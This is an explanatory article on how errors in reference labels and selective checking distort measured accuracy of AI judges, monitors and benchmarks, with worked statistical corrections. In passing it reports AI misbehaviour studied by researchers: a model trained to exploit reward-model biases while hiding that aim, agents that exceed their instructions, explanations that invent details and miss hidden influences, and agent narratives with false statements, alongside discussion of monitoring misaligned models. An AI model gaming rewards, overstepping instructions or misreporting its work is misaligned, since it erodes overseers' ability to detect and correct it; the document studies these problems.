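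The level of detail in the description can affect the score as much as the judge's strictness does. Another model in the same study had learned 52 habits that all served one hidden aim, which was to exploit the biases of the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. With the adapter attached, its answers disclosed 16 of the habits but never the aim. The adapter therefore scores 31% if the description lists the habits and zero if it gives only the aim in one line.

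A description can also be false. Some of the models that Shenoy and colleagues trained never showed the intended behaviour when tested. A judge relying on the description would still credit an adapter for reporting that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues guarded against this by checking that each of their 56 models showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

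Some researchers want a written account of what happens inside a model while it processes text. They can't plant a known answer as easily here, so they need another reference to score against. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe "features", patterns in a model's internal numbers that become active on related inputs, such as the names of cities. A judge compared each new description with a "gold" description of the same feature from Neuronpedia, a public database.

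Those gold descriptions came from automated interpretability, in which software generates a description of a feature from the text that activates it most strongly. Because the descriptions are another model's summaries, an explainer that writes a better one can score lower.

Li and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't assume the gold descriptions are correct. A "simulator" model reads a description and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. All the results below are on a scale with a maximum of 100.

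| Source of the description | Similarity to gold description | Predicts real activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, light training | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with internal activity aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Gold descriptions themselves | 100 | 43.3 |

The gold descriptions score 100 for similarity by definition, but two of the trained explainers did better than the gold descriptions at predicting the features' activity. The best explainer also differs between the two measures. The Instruct model scored highest on similarity, though not significantly higher than the lightly trained one, and was significantly worse than that model at predicting activity. All three trained explainers beat copying on both measures. The simulator is also an imperfect check, because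 Li and colleagues trained it using Neuronpedia's descriptions.

### Useful explanations full of unsupported claims

Natural language autoencoders train mostly without gold descriptions. A verbalizer model turns a snapshot of another model's internal activity into a short text. A reconstructor model then predicts the snapshot from that text, and training rewards the verbalizer when the prediction is close to the original.

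*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction can't show that a reader will learn the truth. For example, if the verbalizer consistently swapped the words "buyer" and "seller", the reconstructor could learn to swap them back. The reconstruction score would stay the same, but the text would mislead a person reading it. Researchers therefore have to test the text itself.

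Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave separate judges only what each needed. One judge saw an explanation but not the original text, and used it to answer questions about that text, such as its topic or tense. Another saw both and checked each claim in the explanation against the original. (A third assessed the writing.)

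For four autoencoders released by Anthropic, the first judge answered 79–86% of the classification questions correctly and picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. But 76–93% of the claims in the explanations were either unsupported or contradicted by the text. One example shows how the judge could score well despite these errors. The original text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could tell the text was about someone's real name but would get the name wrong.

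A judge might answer such questions from the general subject alone, so as a control, Lek and colleagues also gave the judge the explanation of a similar text with a different answer. If Alice lends Bob a book in one text and Bob lends it to Alice in the other, an explanation that mentions only the loan of a book doesn't help the judge distinguish them. The researchers trained three autoencoders of their own. Early in training, the judge was typically two to three times as confident in the correct answer with the right explanation as with the rival one. After a few hundred updates, it was three to eleven times as confident. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims also rose. A different training method the researchers propose kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the rise in such claims.

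Lek and colleagues make clear that the 76–93% reflects whether the text supports the claims, not whether the claims are accurate about the model's computation. The second judge compares the explanation with the text the model was reading, but the model may also represent things the text doesn't mention, such as what it expects to come next. A true account of that expectation could count as unsupported. Invented surnames are hard to explain this way, though.

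Denamganaï tested whether a monitor could use the explanations to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. For 96 conversations with one model and 93 with another, a generator wrote a short account that was true according to the transcript, then made rivals by changing one or two of its claims. Monitors ranked these accounts using either the explanation or the transcript. Since the true account might stand out by its style, each monitor also ranked the accounts with evidence from the wrong conversation. The score is the share of the possible improvement over this floor:

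gain = (score with the right evidence − floor) / (perfect score − floor)

| What the language-model judge read | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B | Gain, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's explanation | 12% | about 25% |
| Transcript | 92–100% | 92–100% |

The explanations did preserve the general subject. When the task was only to identify which conversation an account described, monitors that used the Qwen autoencoder had gains of 58% to 74%. This fits the results of Lek and colleagues, who asked mostly about broad properties of a text. Both studies suggest that these explanations are like coarse captions with invented details, which could be adequate for sorting conversations by topic but not for deciding whether an agent did something specific.

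A monitor with the transcript already knows what happened in the conversation, so explanations would be more valuable if they revealed something the transcript can't, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï determined whether it had by running the model again without the hint. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the model's internal activity, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Monitors reading the explanations recovered little information about that influence once Denamganaï had removed a shortcut that depended on knowing the right answers.

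Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also tested whether explanations reveal that a hint misled a model and whether they expose a silent fabrication. Their changes reduced false claims and improved scores on these tests. Scores on every test rose early in training, but longer training could lower some of them, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction might train for too long.

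*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses stories and marketplace scenes built from fixed templates, so the researchers can compute exactly what each snapshot contains and don't need a judge to decide whether a claim is true. However, the scenes are artificial, and explanations may behave differently on ordinary text.

### Oversight experiments and their answer keys

Researchers in scalable oversight study how people, or weaker models, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Experimenters usually measure how often the judge picks the answer marked correct in an answer key, so errors in the key make this measurement less accurate.

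Suppose the answer key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong on a random 10% of them. A judge scores a point by being right where the key is right, or wrong where the key is wrong. A judge with a true accuracy of 95% then scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 78%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better judge still scores higher.

Errors in the answer key that aren't random can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys because they are trick questions that fooled whoever wrote the key. Method A helps the judge see through all the tricks, while method B leaves the judge fooled by every one.

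| | Right answers where the key is right (900) | Right answers where the key is wrong (100) | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 850 | 100 | 95% | 85% |
| Method B | 850 | 0 | 85% | 95% |

This is the extreme case, but if A never repeats the key's mistakes, B needs to repeat only 51 of the 100 to score higher than A. If B's errors fell at random, it would repeat about 15. The danger is greatest when a model wrote the key and a similar model is the judge. Model-written keys can contain many errors, as Krumdick and colleagues found with GPT-4's reference answers.

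Even with a perfect answer key, the judge's accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever an AI system says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when allowed to choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school maths questions, chose the correct one over 90% of the time. The trusting judge would therefore be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

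One proposed measure of an oversight method is how much an AI system gains by telling the truth. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true answer when the system argues for it, and 0.6 to the false answer when the system argues for that instead, the advantage is log(0.8) − log(0.6) = 0.29. In a small experiment with 100 questions and one judge, debate gave truth a larger advantage than the other methods tested. The measure depends on the answer key, because the experimenters use it to decide which side is arguing for the truth. Where the key is wrong, an advantage for truth counts as an advantage for lying. If 10% of the key's answers were wrong at random and the judge responded equally to truth on those questions, the measured advantage would fall from 0.29 to 0.23.

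A yes-or-no key also can't show whether a judge rejected a flawed solution for the right reason. A judge that rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions scores 80%, even if it identifies the real flaw in only 50. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that we can be less confident that an oversight method will work on harder problems if we don't know why judges reject solutions. They assembled five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions that experts either confirmed as correct or annotated with the specific errors.

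These annotations could help explain why debate works less well on hard questions, if it does. Judges might find the arguments harder to follow, or debaters on both sides might rely more on false but persuasive points. Accuracy would fall either way, but only the second gives debaters a reason to be dishonest. Because the annotations record the real flaws, researchers can check whether the winning debater pointed to one.

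The researchers selected some of the flawed solutions because they were difficult, and created others by prompting models to introduce errors, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. Experts outperformed the best models on some of the tasks, which gives some reassurance about the annotations. But judges are scored against these written descriptions, so a judge who finds a real flaw that the experts missed may get no credit for it. Someone also has to decide whether a critique matches the annotation, which again raises the problem of how strict to be.

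### METR's review of a risk report

Outside reviewers of an AI company face a similar problem when the company writes the record they work from. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low, partly because Anthropic would probably catch or limit harmful behaviour. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, and the public version of the report has redactions.

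Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI risks, reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

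The reviewers also had limited information. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more information for its companion study of the risks from automating AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

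In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had a fuller record than the public, but Anthropic had written both versions. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

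## When only some outputs are checked: verification bias

In the calculations above, every output had a reference label, even if some labels were wrong. But a careful check can take an expert a long time, so evaluators often check only some outputs, and they may use the judge's verdicts to decide which. Choosing them this way distorts the judge's measured accuracy even if every check is correct.

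Medical researchers distinguish two versions of the problem. In partial verification, some cases never receive the reference test. In differential verification, different cases receive different reference tests.

### Reviewing only the flags

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work, and 200 of them contain misbehaviour. A monitor flags 150 of the bad transcripts and 98 of the good ones, so its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is 99%.

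Reviewers read all 248 flagged transcripts and judge each one correctly, but they don't read the other 9,752. They find 150 bad transcripts, all of which the monitor flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Its specificity appears to be zero, because every good transcript the reviewers read was a false alarm. Most readers would realize that something had gone wrong if they saw a specificity of zero, but a sensitivity of 100% is easier to believe. The review measures precision correctly, at 150 / 248 = 60%, because precision depends only on the flagged transcripts.

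To estimate sensitivity, the company also has to read some unflagged transcripts. Suppose it picks 98 at random, about one in a hundred. Only 50 of the 9,752 unflagged transcripts are bad, so the sample will usually contain none or one, and each bad transcript in it adds about 100 to the estimated number in the whole pool.

| Bad transcripts among the 98 | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
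|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 100 | 60% |
| 2 | 8% | 199 | 43% |

The monitor's true sensitivity is 75%, but this sample can't produce any estimate between 60% and 100%. Finding no bad transcripts in the sample is also weak evidence that the monitor's sensitivity is high. If 3% of the unflagged transcripts were bad, its sensitivity would be only 34%, yet a sample of 98 would still contain no bad transcripts about one time in 20. With 2,000 random checks, the estimate would fall within about six points of the true figure roughly two times in three.

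*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of agents that exceed their instructions, checked three of its judges on ten cases each. For each judge, the researchers chose four cases it had flagged, three it had passed and three borderline ones, then weighted the results to reflect the full set. One judge had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 1.00, but that recall means only that the few passed cases they checked contained no misses. The paper says the check was meant to detect serious miscalibration and doesn't give a tight error bound.

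### Correcting for the choice of cases

The best-known correction for partial verification comes from Begg and Greenes. It starts from Bayes' theorem, which expresses sensitivity in terms of quantities that are easier to estimate:

P(flag | bad) = P(bad | flag) × P(flag) / [P(bad | flag) × P(flag) + P(bad | no flag) × P(no flag)]

Every case has a verdict, so the evaluator knows how many cases the judge flagged. The evaluator doesn't know how many flagged or unflagged cases are bad, but can estimate both shares from the checked cases. Let n1 and n0 be the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and b1 and b0 the shares of checked cases in each group that turned out bad. Then

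corrected sensitivity = n1 × b1 / (n1 × b1 + n0 × b0)

corrected specificity = n0 × (1 − b0) / [n0 × (1 − b0) + n1 × (1 − b1)]

Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, use data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them then had coronary angiography, an invasive test used as the gold standard. Doctors sent 30% of the patients with a positive scan for angiography, but only 3.5% of those with a negative scan.

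| | Disease | No disease | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Scan negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the checked patients alone, the scan has a sensitivity of 195 / 200 = 97.5% and a specificity of 39 / 271 = 14.4%. The correction scales each row up to its full size. The 1,423 positive scans then include about 650 patients with the disease, and the 1,265 negative scans include about 144. That gives a sensitivity of 650 / 794 = 82% and a specificity of 59%. The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five checked patients who had the disease despite a negative scan. One more or one fewer would move it by about three percentage points.

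Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result. The evaluator weights each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked, so that it also represents similar unchecked cases. Each checked patient with a positive scan counts 1,423 / 427 = 3.3 times, and each with a negative scan counts 1,265 / 44 = 28.75 times. The five missed patients therefore count as about 144, as before.

The weights are most useful when the chance of a check depends on more than the verdict. Suppose that 1,000 of the company's 9,752 unflagged transcripts involve payments, and that these contain 40 of the 50 missed failures. Reviewers read half of the payment transcripts and find 20 failures, then read a tenth of the others and find one. Weighting gives 20 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 50 misses, which leads to the correct sensitivity of 75%. If the company instead treated its 1,375 checks as one random sample, it would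 estimate 149 misses and a sensitivity of 50%.

When there are many such facts, each combination may have too few checked cases, so analysts fit a statistical model instead. They can model the chance that a case is bad, as extended versions of the Begg–Greenes method do, or the chance that someone checks it, which determines the weights. Arifin and Yusof also describe an estimator that uses both models and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct.

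### What the corrections assume

All these methods assume that, among cases with the same verdict and the same recorded facts, bad cases are as likely to be checked as good ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", a confusing name because the choice of which cases to check can still depend heavily on the verdict and the recorded facts.

If the company had not recorded which transcripts involved payments, the assumption would fail, and the analyst could not tell from the data that 50% was wrong. The same happens if reviewers pick transcripts on a hunch, if a customer's complaint prompts a check and nobody logs the reason, or if an agent that misbehaves is more likely to crash and lose its transcript. In medicine, a doctor may order the invasive test because a patient looks ill in a way the study didn't record.

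An analyst can still estimate how much an unrecorded reason would matter. Zhou extended the Begg–Greenes method by adding the ratio of a bad case's chance of being checked to a good case's. In the payments example, reviewers checked 42% of the bad unflagged transcripts and 14% of the good ones, and entering that ratio of three restores the sensitivity of 75%. In real studies the ratio is usually unknown, so the analyst tries a range of values. In the payments example, ratios from one to five would give sensitivities from 50% to 83%.

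The corrections also work only if every kind of case has some chance of being checked. If reviewers read only flagged transcripts, the weight for an unflagged one would be one divided by zero. Estimating how many bad transcripts the monitor missed would then require outside information. A company that knew from another source that 2% of its transcripts were bad could work out that it had 200 bad transcripts and that the monitor had caught 75% of them. If it wrongly believed that 3% were bad, it would calculate that the monitor had caught 50%.

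Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, recognized this problem in their own results. They compared how people and language models screened titles and abstracts for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. A record counted as eligible only after someone had read the full paper. Of 1,131 records, the review team sought the full text of 922 and obtained 859, of which 316 were eligible. The team did not seek the full texts of the other 209 records because every screening procedure used to decide which ones to seek had excluded them.

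The two human procedures and two runs of GPT-5.4 each recovered between 82.3% and 82.9% of the 316 eligible papers. The researchers call this "operational" recall because of partial verification bias. If 10% of the 209 excluded records were eligible, a procedure that found 260 of the 316 papers and helped to exclude those eligible records would have a recall of 77% instead of 82%.

The recall figures may also favour the procedures that chose which papers the team retrieved. Some of the model runs had no influence on that choice. If one of those runs was the only procedure to retain an eligible paper, the paper wasn't among the 316, and the run got no credit for it.

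### Different checks for different cases

Evaluators can cover every case by checking some less thoroughly, but this introduces differential verification. Suppose experts read the monitor's 248 flagged transcripts in full, while assistants read only summaries of the other 9,752. If the assistants find 20 of the 50 failures the monitor missed and never mark a good transcript as a failure, the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 150 / 170 = 88%. If they also mark 1% of the good transcripts they read as failures, they add 97 false "misses", and the apparent sensitivity drops to 56%.

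*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examines a system that looks for errors in medical answers. One model answered questions about European heart guidelines, and another, the verifier, compared each claim in the answers with passages from the guidelines. The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the verifier flagged on its first pass and found that only 284 were real errors, which a physician confirmed.

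This evidence alone could not show which errors the verifier missed. The researchers ran it with four different ways of retrieving passages and listed an error only if at least one of the four versions had flagged it, so together the versions were bound to catch all 59 distinct errors on the list.

The physician therefore also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. A stronger model had already re-examined 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. The physician saw all 11 and found three wrong, then saw 89 of the other 289 and found two wrong. The raw error rate is 5%, but the disputed claims were much more likely to be in the sample, so the researchers weighted the two groups by size:

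miss rate = (289 / 300) × (2 / 89) + (11 / 300) × (3 / 11) = 3.2%

At this rate, the verifier would have missed about 452 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims, with a confidence interval of 95 to 963. It caught 284 errors, so it would have found about 39% of the total, or anywhere from 23% to 75%. Even this range is only a rough guide, because flagged and accepted claims were judged by different standards. The researchers compared flagged claims with the text of the guidelines, and didn't count a claim as an error if another medical source supported it and the guidelines didn't directly contradict it. The physician judged accepted claims for clinical correctness.

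The order of tests can cause a related problem. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) studies cancer screening trials in which patients have a second test only if the first is negative. The second test's sensitivity in such a trial may differ from its sensitivity if everyone had it. For example, one monitor might flag 150 of 200 bad transcripts. If a second monitor would catch 140 of those 150 and 20 of the other 50, its sensitivity is 80%. If it is run only on the transcripts that the first monitor passed, its measured sensitivity is 40%.

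### Re-examining only the disagreements

To save effort, evaluators often accept a label whenever the judge and the reference agree, and send only the disagreements to a better check. Medical researchers call this discrepant or discrepancy analysis. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists generally advise against it because it gives biased estimates.

A study of AI agents that operate desktop software shows how verification bias works. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each task in the OSWorld benchmark ten times, then had a judge choose the best attempt. The judge read a written narrative of each attempt and saw its first and last screenshots. The judge's choice mattered on 159 tasks, where some attempts passed OSWorld's test scripts and others failed.

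The judge chose an attempt that the scripts had passed on 78.4% of these tasks. The researchers then inspected the 35 tasks where it had chosen one that the scripts had failed. They decided that the judge was wrong on only 12 of them, and raised its accuracy to 92.8%. (The counts actually give 78.0% and 92.5%.)

This kind of review can't lower the figure. The 124 agreements count as correct regardless, and each of the 35 disagreements either stays an error or becomes a success. Even a reviewer who decided by coin toss would, on average, turn about half of the disagreements into successes, raising the judge's measured accuracy from 78% to 89%. The improvement alone is therefore weak evidence of the judge's quality.

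But in some cases the scripts were wrong. Each one accepts a single predefined solution, and many desktop tasks have several. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a revised version of the benchmark. In one, an agent had to change the browser's language to Korean, and the script marked it as failed because it used typed commands instead of the menus. In another, the agent had to name a photograph after the mountain it showed. The script accepted "Mount Hua" and "Huashan Mountain" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan".

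Of the judge's 12 remaining errors, eight came from false statements in the narratives, such as one with a missing minus sign. In the other four, the agent had undone its own correct work by clicking around afterwards. The judge chose these attempts over ones where a short program had done everything in one step, apparently because their narratives were more eventful.

The review also raised the agent's success rate on the whole benchmark from 69.9% to 76.3%. Comparing that with the published human score of 72.36% would be fair only if people's failed attempts had also been reviewed.

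Laboratory researchers can also be tempted to recheck only the disagreements. *Field suitability and diagnostic accuracy of the Biocentric® open real-time PCR platform* evaluates a test that measures HIV in blood. At one threshold, the test disagreed with the reference on 19 samples. Technicians retested 15 of these on the same platform, and 10 then agreed with the reference. When the researchers recalculated the results, both sensitivity and specificity rose. Samples that had agreed the first time were not retested, so any that would have disagreed on a second test still counted as agreeing.

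*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles this better. The researchers investigated the disagreements and reported what they found, but left the original accuracy figures unchanged. Readers can see why the two tests disagreed without mistaking the explanation for a new measurement. Modified forms of discrepancy analysis retest some of the agreements as well as the disagreements, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say it's not yet clear whether this removes enough of the bias.

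### Checking passes as well as failures

The 92.8% would be too high if the scripts sometimes passed attempts that had failed, because the judge would get credit for choosing them. To look for such cases, Cui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 361 OSWorld tasks and checked every run that the scripts had passed. They found no false passes. Two annotators then examined the runs that the scripts had failed. One identified 37 successes and the other 35, agreeing on 34. Where the annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the script's verdict.

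This suggests that the one-sided review did little to bias the accuracy estimate for the narrative-reading judge, though the two studies used different agents. For the judge's true accuracy to be no higher than the estimate before the review, 23 of the 124 agreements, or 19%, would have to be wrong. That seems very unlikely if OSWorld's scripts rarely or never pass a failed run.

Cui and colleagues used their corrected labels to score eight automated judges. The best judge's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 92.9%. The weakest judge's accuracy rose only from 70.2% to 73.8%, and its recall fell from 73.5% to 72.8%. Recall can't fall when reviewers look only at a judge's disagreements with the reference. It could fall here because the researchers had corrected the labels without regard to any judge's verdict, so judges lost credit for wrongly agreeing with a script.

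Some other audits of computer-use benchmarks cover only the failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had completed the task, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. The researchers state that they can't estimate from this audit how many recorded successes were false.

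Dong and colleagues were more careful about cases where their own labellers agreed. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and people reviewed the 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. No one reviewed the other 46, so those labels could still be wrong if both models made the same mistake.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviews every failed run on a set of web tasks and changes a failure to a success only if the evidence clearly supports it. This rule prevents undeserved changes, but because the review covers only failed runs, it can only raise an agent's score.

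Robot benchmarks show that errors in the unchecked outputs can matter more than errors in the checked ones. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audited the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task, looking for both false successes and false failures. For a robot-control model called Evo-1, the audit reversed 5.8% of the successes and 3.9% of the failures, which lowered the success rate from 68.3% to 65.5%. Correcting only the failures would have raised it to about 69.5%. The scores of the three other models also fell, by 3.1 to 3.4 points. Two annotators confirmed every defect the audit reported and found no real defects in a random sample of 50 candidates it had discarded.

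The simplest solution is to check every output. *ATBench* (2026) is a set of 1,000 agent transcripts for testing whether judges can recognize unsafe behaviour. Five of its researchers read all the transcripts before release and changed four labels from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe.

When that would take too much work, evaluators can sample both accepted and rejected outputs and weight the results. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a judge that scores agents' work in 16 desktop applications. For each application, they drew 30 runs that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected, and three annotators labelled them without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 accepted runs, 475 were complete successes and five were partial ones. Of the 480 rejected runs, 25 were complete successes. After the researchers weighted the results by how often the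 judge accepted runs in each application, its agreement with the human labels was 97.0%, with a kappa of 0.94.

The judge's reported false-negative rate of 5.2% is the share of rejected runs that had succeeded (25 of 480). Sensitivity depends instead on the share of successful runs that the judge rejected, which is about 4.5% after weighting. The two figures are close here because the judge accepted about half of all runs. If it accepted only 5% of runs, with the same error rates among accepted and rejected runs, it would reject about half of all successful runs, giving a sensitivity of roughly 50%.

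The result also depends on what counts as a success. Annotators rated 406 of the rejected runs as partial successes. Shi and colleagues use the judge to select training data, so they want it to reject these runs. If partial successes counted as positive, none of the judge's acceptances would be wrong, but its sensitivity would be only about 56%.

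## Correcting a score with a trusted sample

Evaluators can check a sample of accepted and rejected outputs to estimate how often a judge is wrong, then use the same sample to correct the score. Each output in this calibration sample has both the judge's verdict and a more trusted label, usually from a person. We assume at first that the person is always right.

### Working backwards from the pass rate

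A judge passes 65% of a system's answers. It has a sensitivity of 90% (it passes 90% of right answers) and a specificity of 70% (it rejects 70% of wrong ones). It would pass 30% of the answers if all of them were wrong and 90% if all of them were right. The observed 65% is 35 points into this 60-point range, so about 58% of the answers are right.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of a screening test. Let θ be the true share of right answers, p the judge's pass rate, and Se and Sp its sensitivity and specificity. The judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so

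p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p + Sp − 1 = θ × (Se + Sp − 1), and therefore

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58

The denominator is the judge's Youden's index. The formula fails when this index is zero, because the judge then passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*).

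Lee and colleagues show that, with these error rates, the raw score is correct only for a system that is right 75% of the time. The score is too high for weaker systems and too low for stronger ones. A system that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%.

The formula can give impossible results. Here, any pass rate below 30% would produce a negative share of right answers. This sometimes happens because the error rates come from an unsuitable study, but often because the calibration sample is too small. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in which a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw 5.3%. If the test had wrongly flagged two of the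 32, the corrected figure would have been about −1%.

The same thing happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. In its film data, only three labelled items were from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

A judge that rarely flags anything causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges that look for defects in conversations with AI agents. In one test the judge flagged nothing, which left no signal to correct. If a judge flags 10% of cases but catches only about a fifth of the defects, the true defect rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the exact error rates. The paper presents this range only as a rough illustration, because it measured the judge's sensitivity on types of defect rather than individual turns of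 conversation.

### The uncertainty of a corrected score

A corrected score is less certain than a raw one because the judge's error rates are also estimates. If the judge marks n answers, and the calibration sample contains m1 right answers and m0 wrong ones, the variance is approximately

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m1] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The first term reflects the limited number of judged answers, and the other two reflect the limited number of labels.

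Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers, and a person labels another 200 drawn at random from the same source. The person finds 120 right and 80 wrong. The judge passes 108 of the 120 and 24 of the 80, so its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its estimated specificity is 70%. The raw score has a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 68%, which doesn't include the corrected estimate of 58%. The corrected estimate has a margin of about plus or minus 10 points. Having the judge mark more answers reduces only the uncertainty in the raw score, so even an unlimited number would leave the corrected estimate with a margin of almost 9 points.

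Because the formula divides by the square of Youden's index, halving the index doubles the margin if nothing else changes. In the table, only the judge varies, while the sample sizes and the true share of right answers stay the same.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.9 | ±5 points |
| 90% | 70% | 0.6 | ±10 points |
| 70% | 60% | 0.3 | ±24 points |
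| 60% | 50% | 0.1 | ±75 points |

With the last judge, the interval covers every possible score.

The interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labels. With this adjustment, a judge that correctly rejects all 20 wrong answers in a sample gets an estimated specificity of 95% instead of 100%. In the running example, the later version gives an interval of about 48% to 68%.

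They tested it in simulations with the same error rates as the judge here. The interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values of it, while the adjusted interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. The adjusted intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

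Some researchers use the bootstrap instead, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers resampled the papers and redrew the model's error rates 10,000 times, so their intervals reflect uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the error rates. Their main stated assumption is that the error rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs the model classified.

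### What to label, and whether to use the judge at all

Lee and colleagues show how to divide a fixed number of labels between right and wrong answers. If most of a system's answers are wrong, most of the uncertainty comes from how often the judge passes wrong answers, so more of the labels should go there. Their approximate rule is

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

They suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates. In the running example the ratio is 0.93, close to an equal split. If the judge passed only 40% of answers, the ratio would be 2.6, so about 144 of 200 labels should go to wrong answers. That split would reduce the margin from 12.6 points to 10.6 with an unlimited number of judged answers.

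Nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone has labelled them, so finding 100 wrong answers from a system that is right 95% of the time would take about 2,000 labels. Picking answers the judge rejected would be quicker, but it would bring back verification bias unless the evaluator weighted the results.

An evaluator with 200 labels could also ignore the judge. The person found 60% of the labelled answers right, an estimate with a margin of error of about 7 points. The corrected score has a margin of 10 points, so using this judge makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can give a more precise estimate than the labels alone, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough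 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

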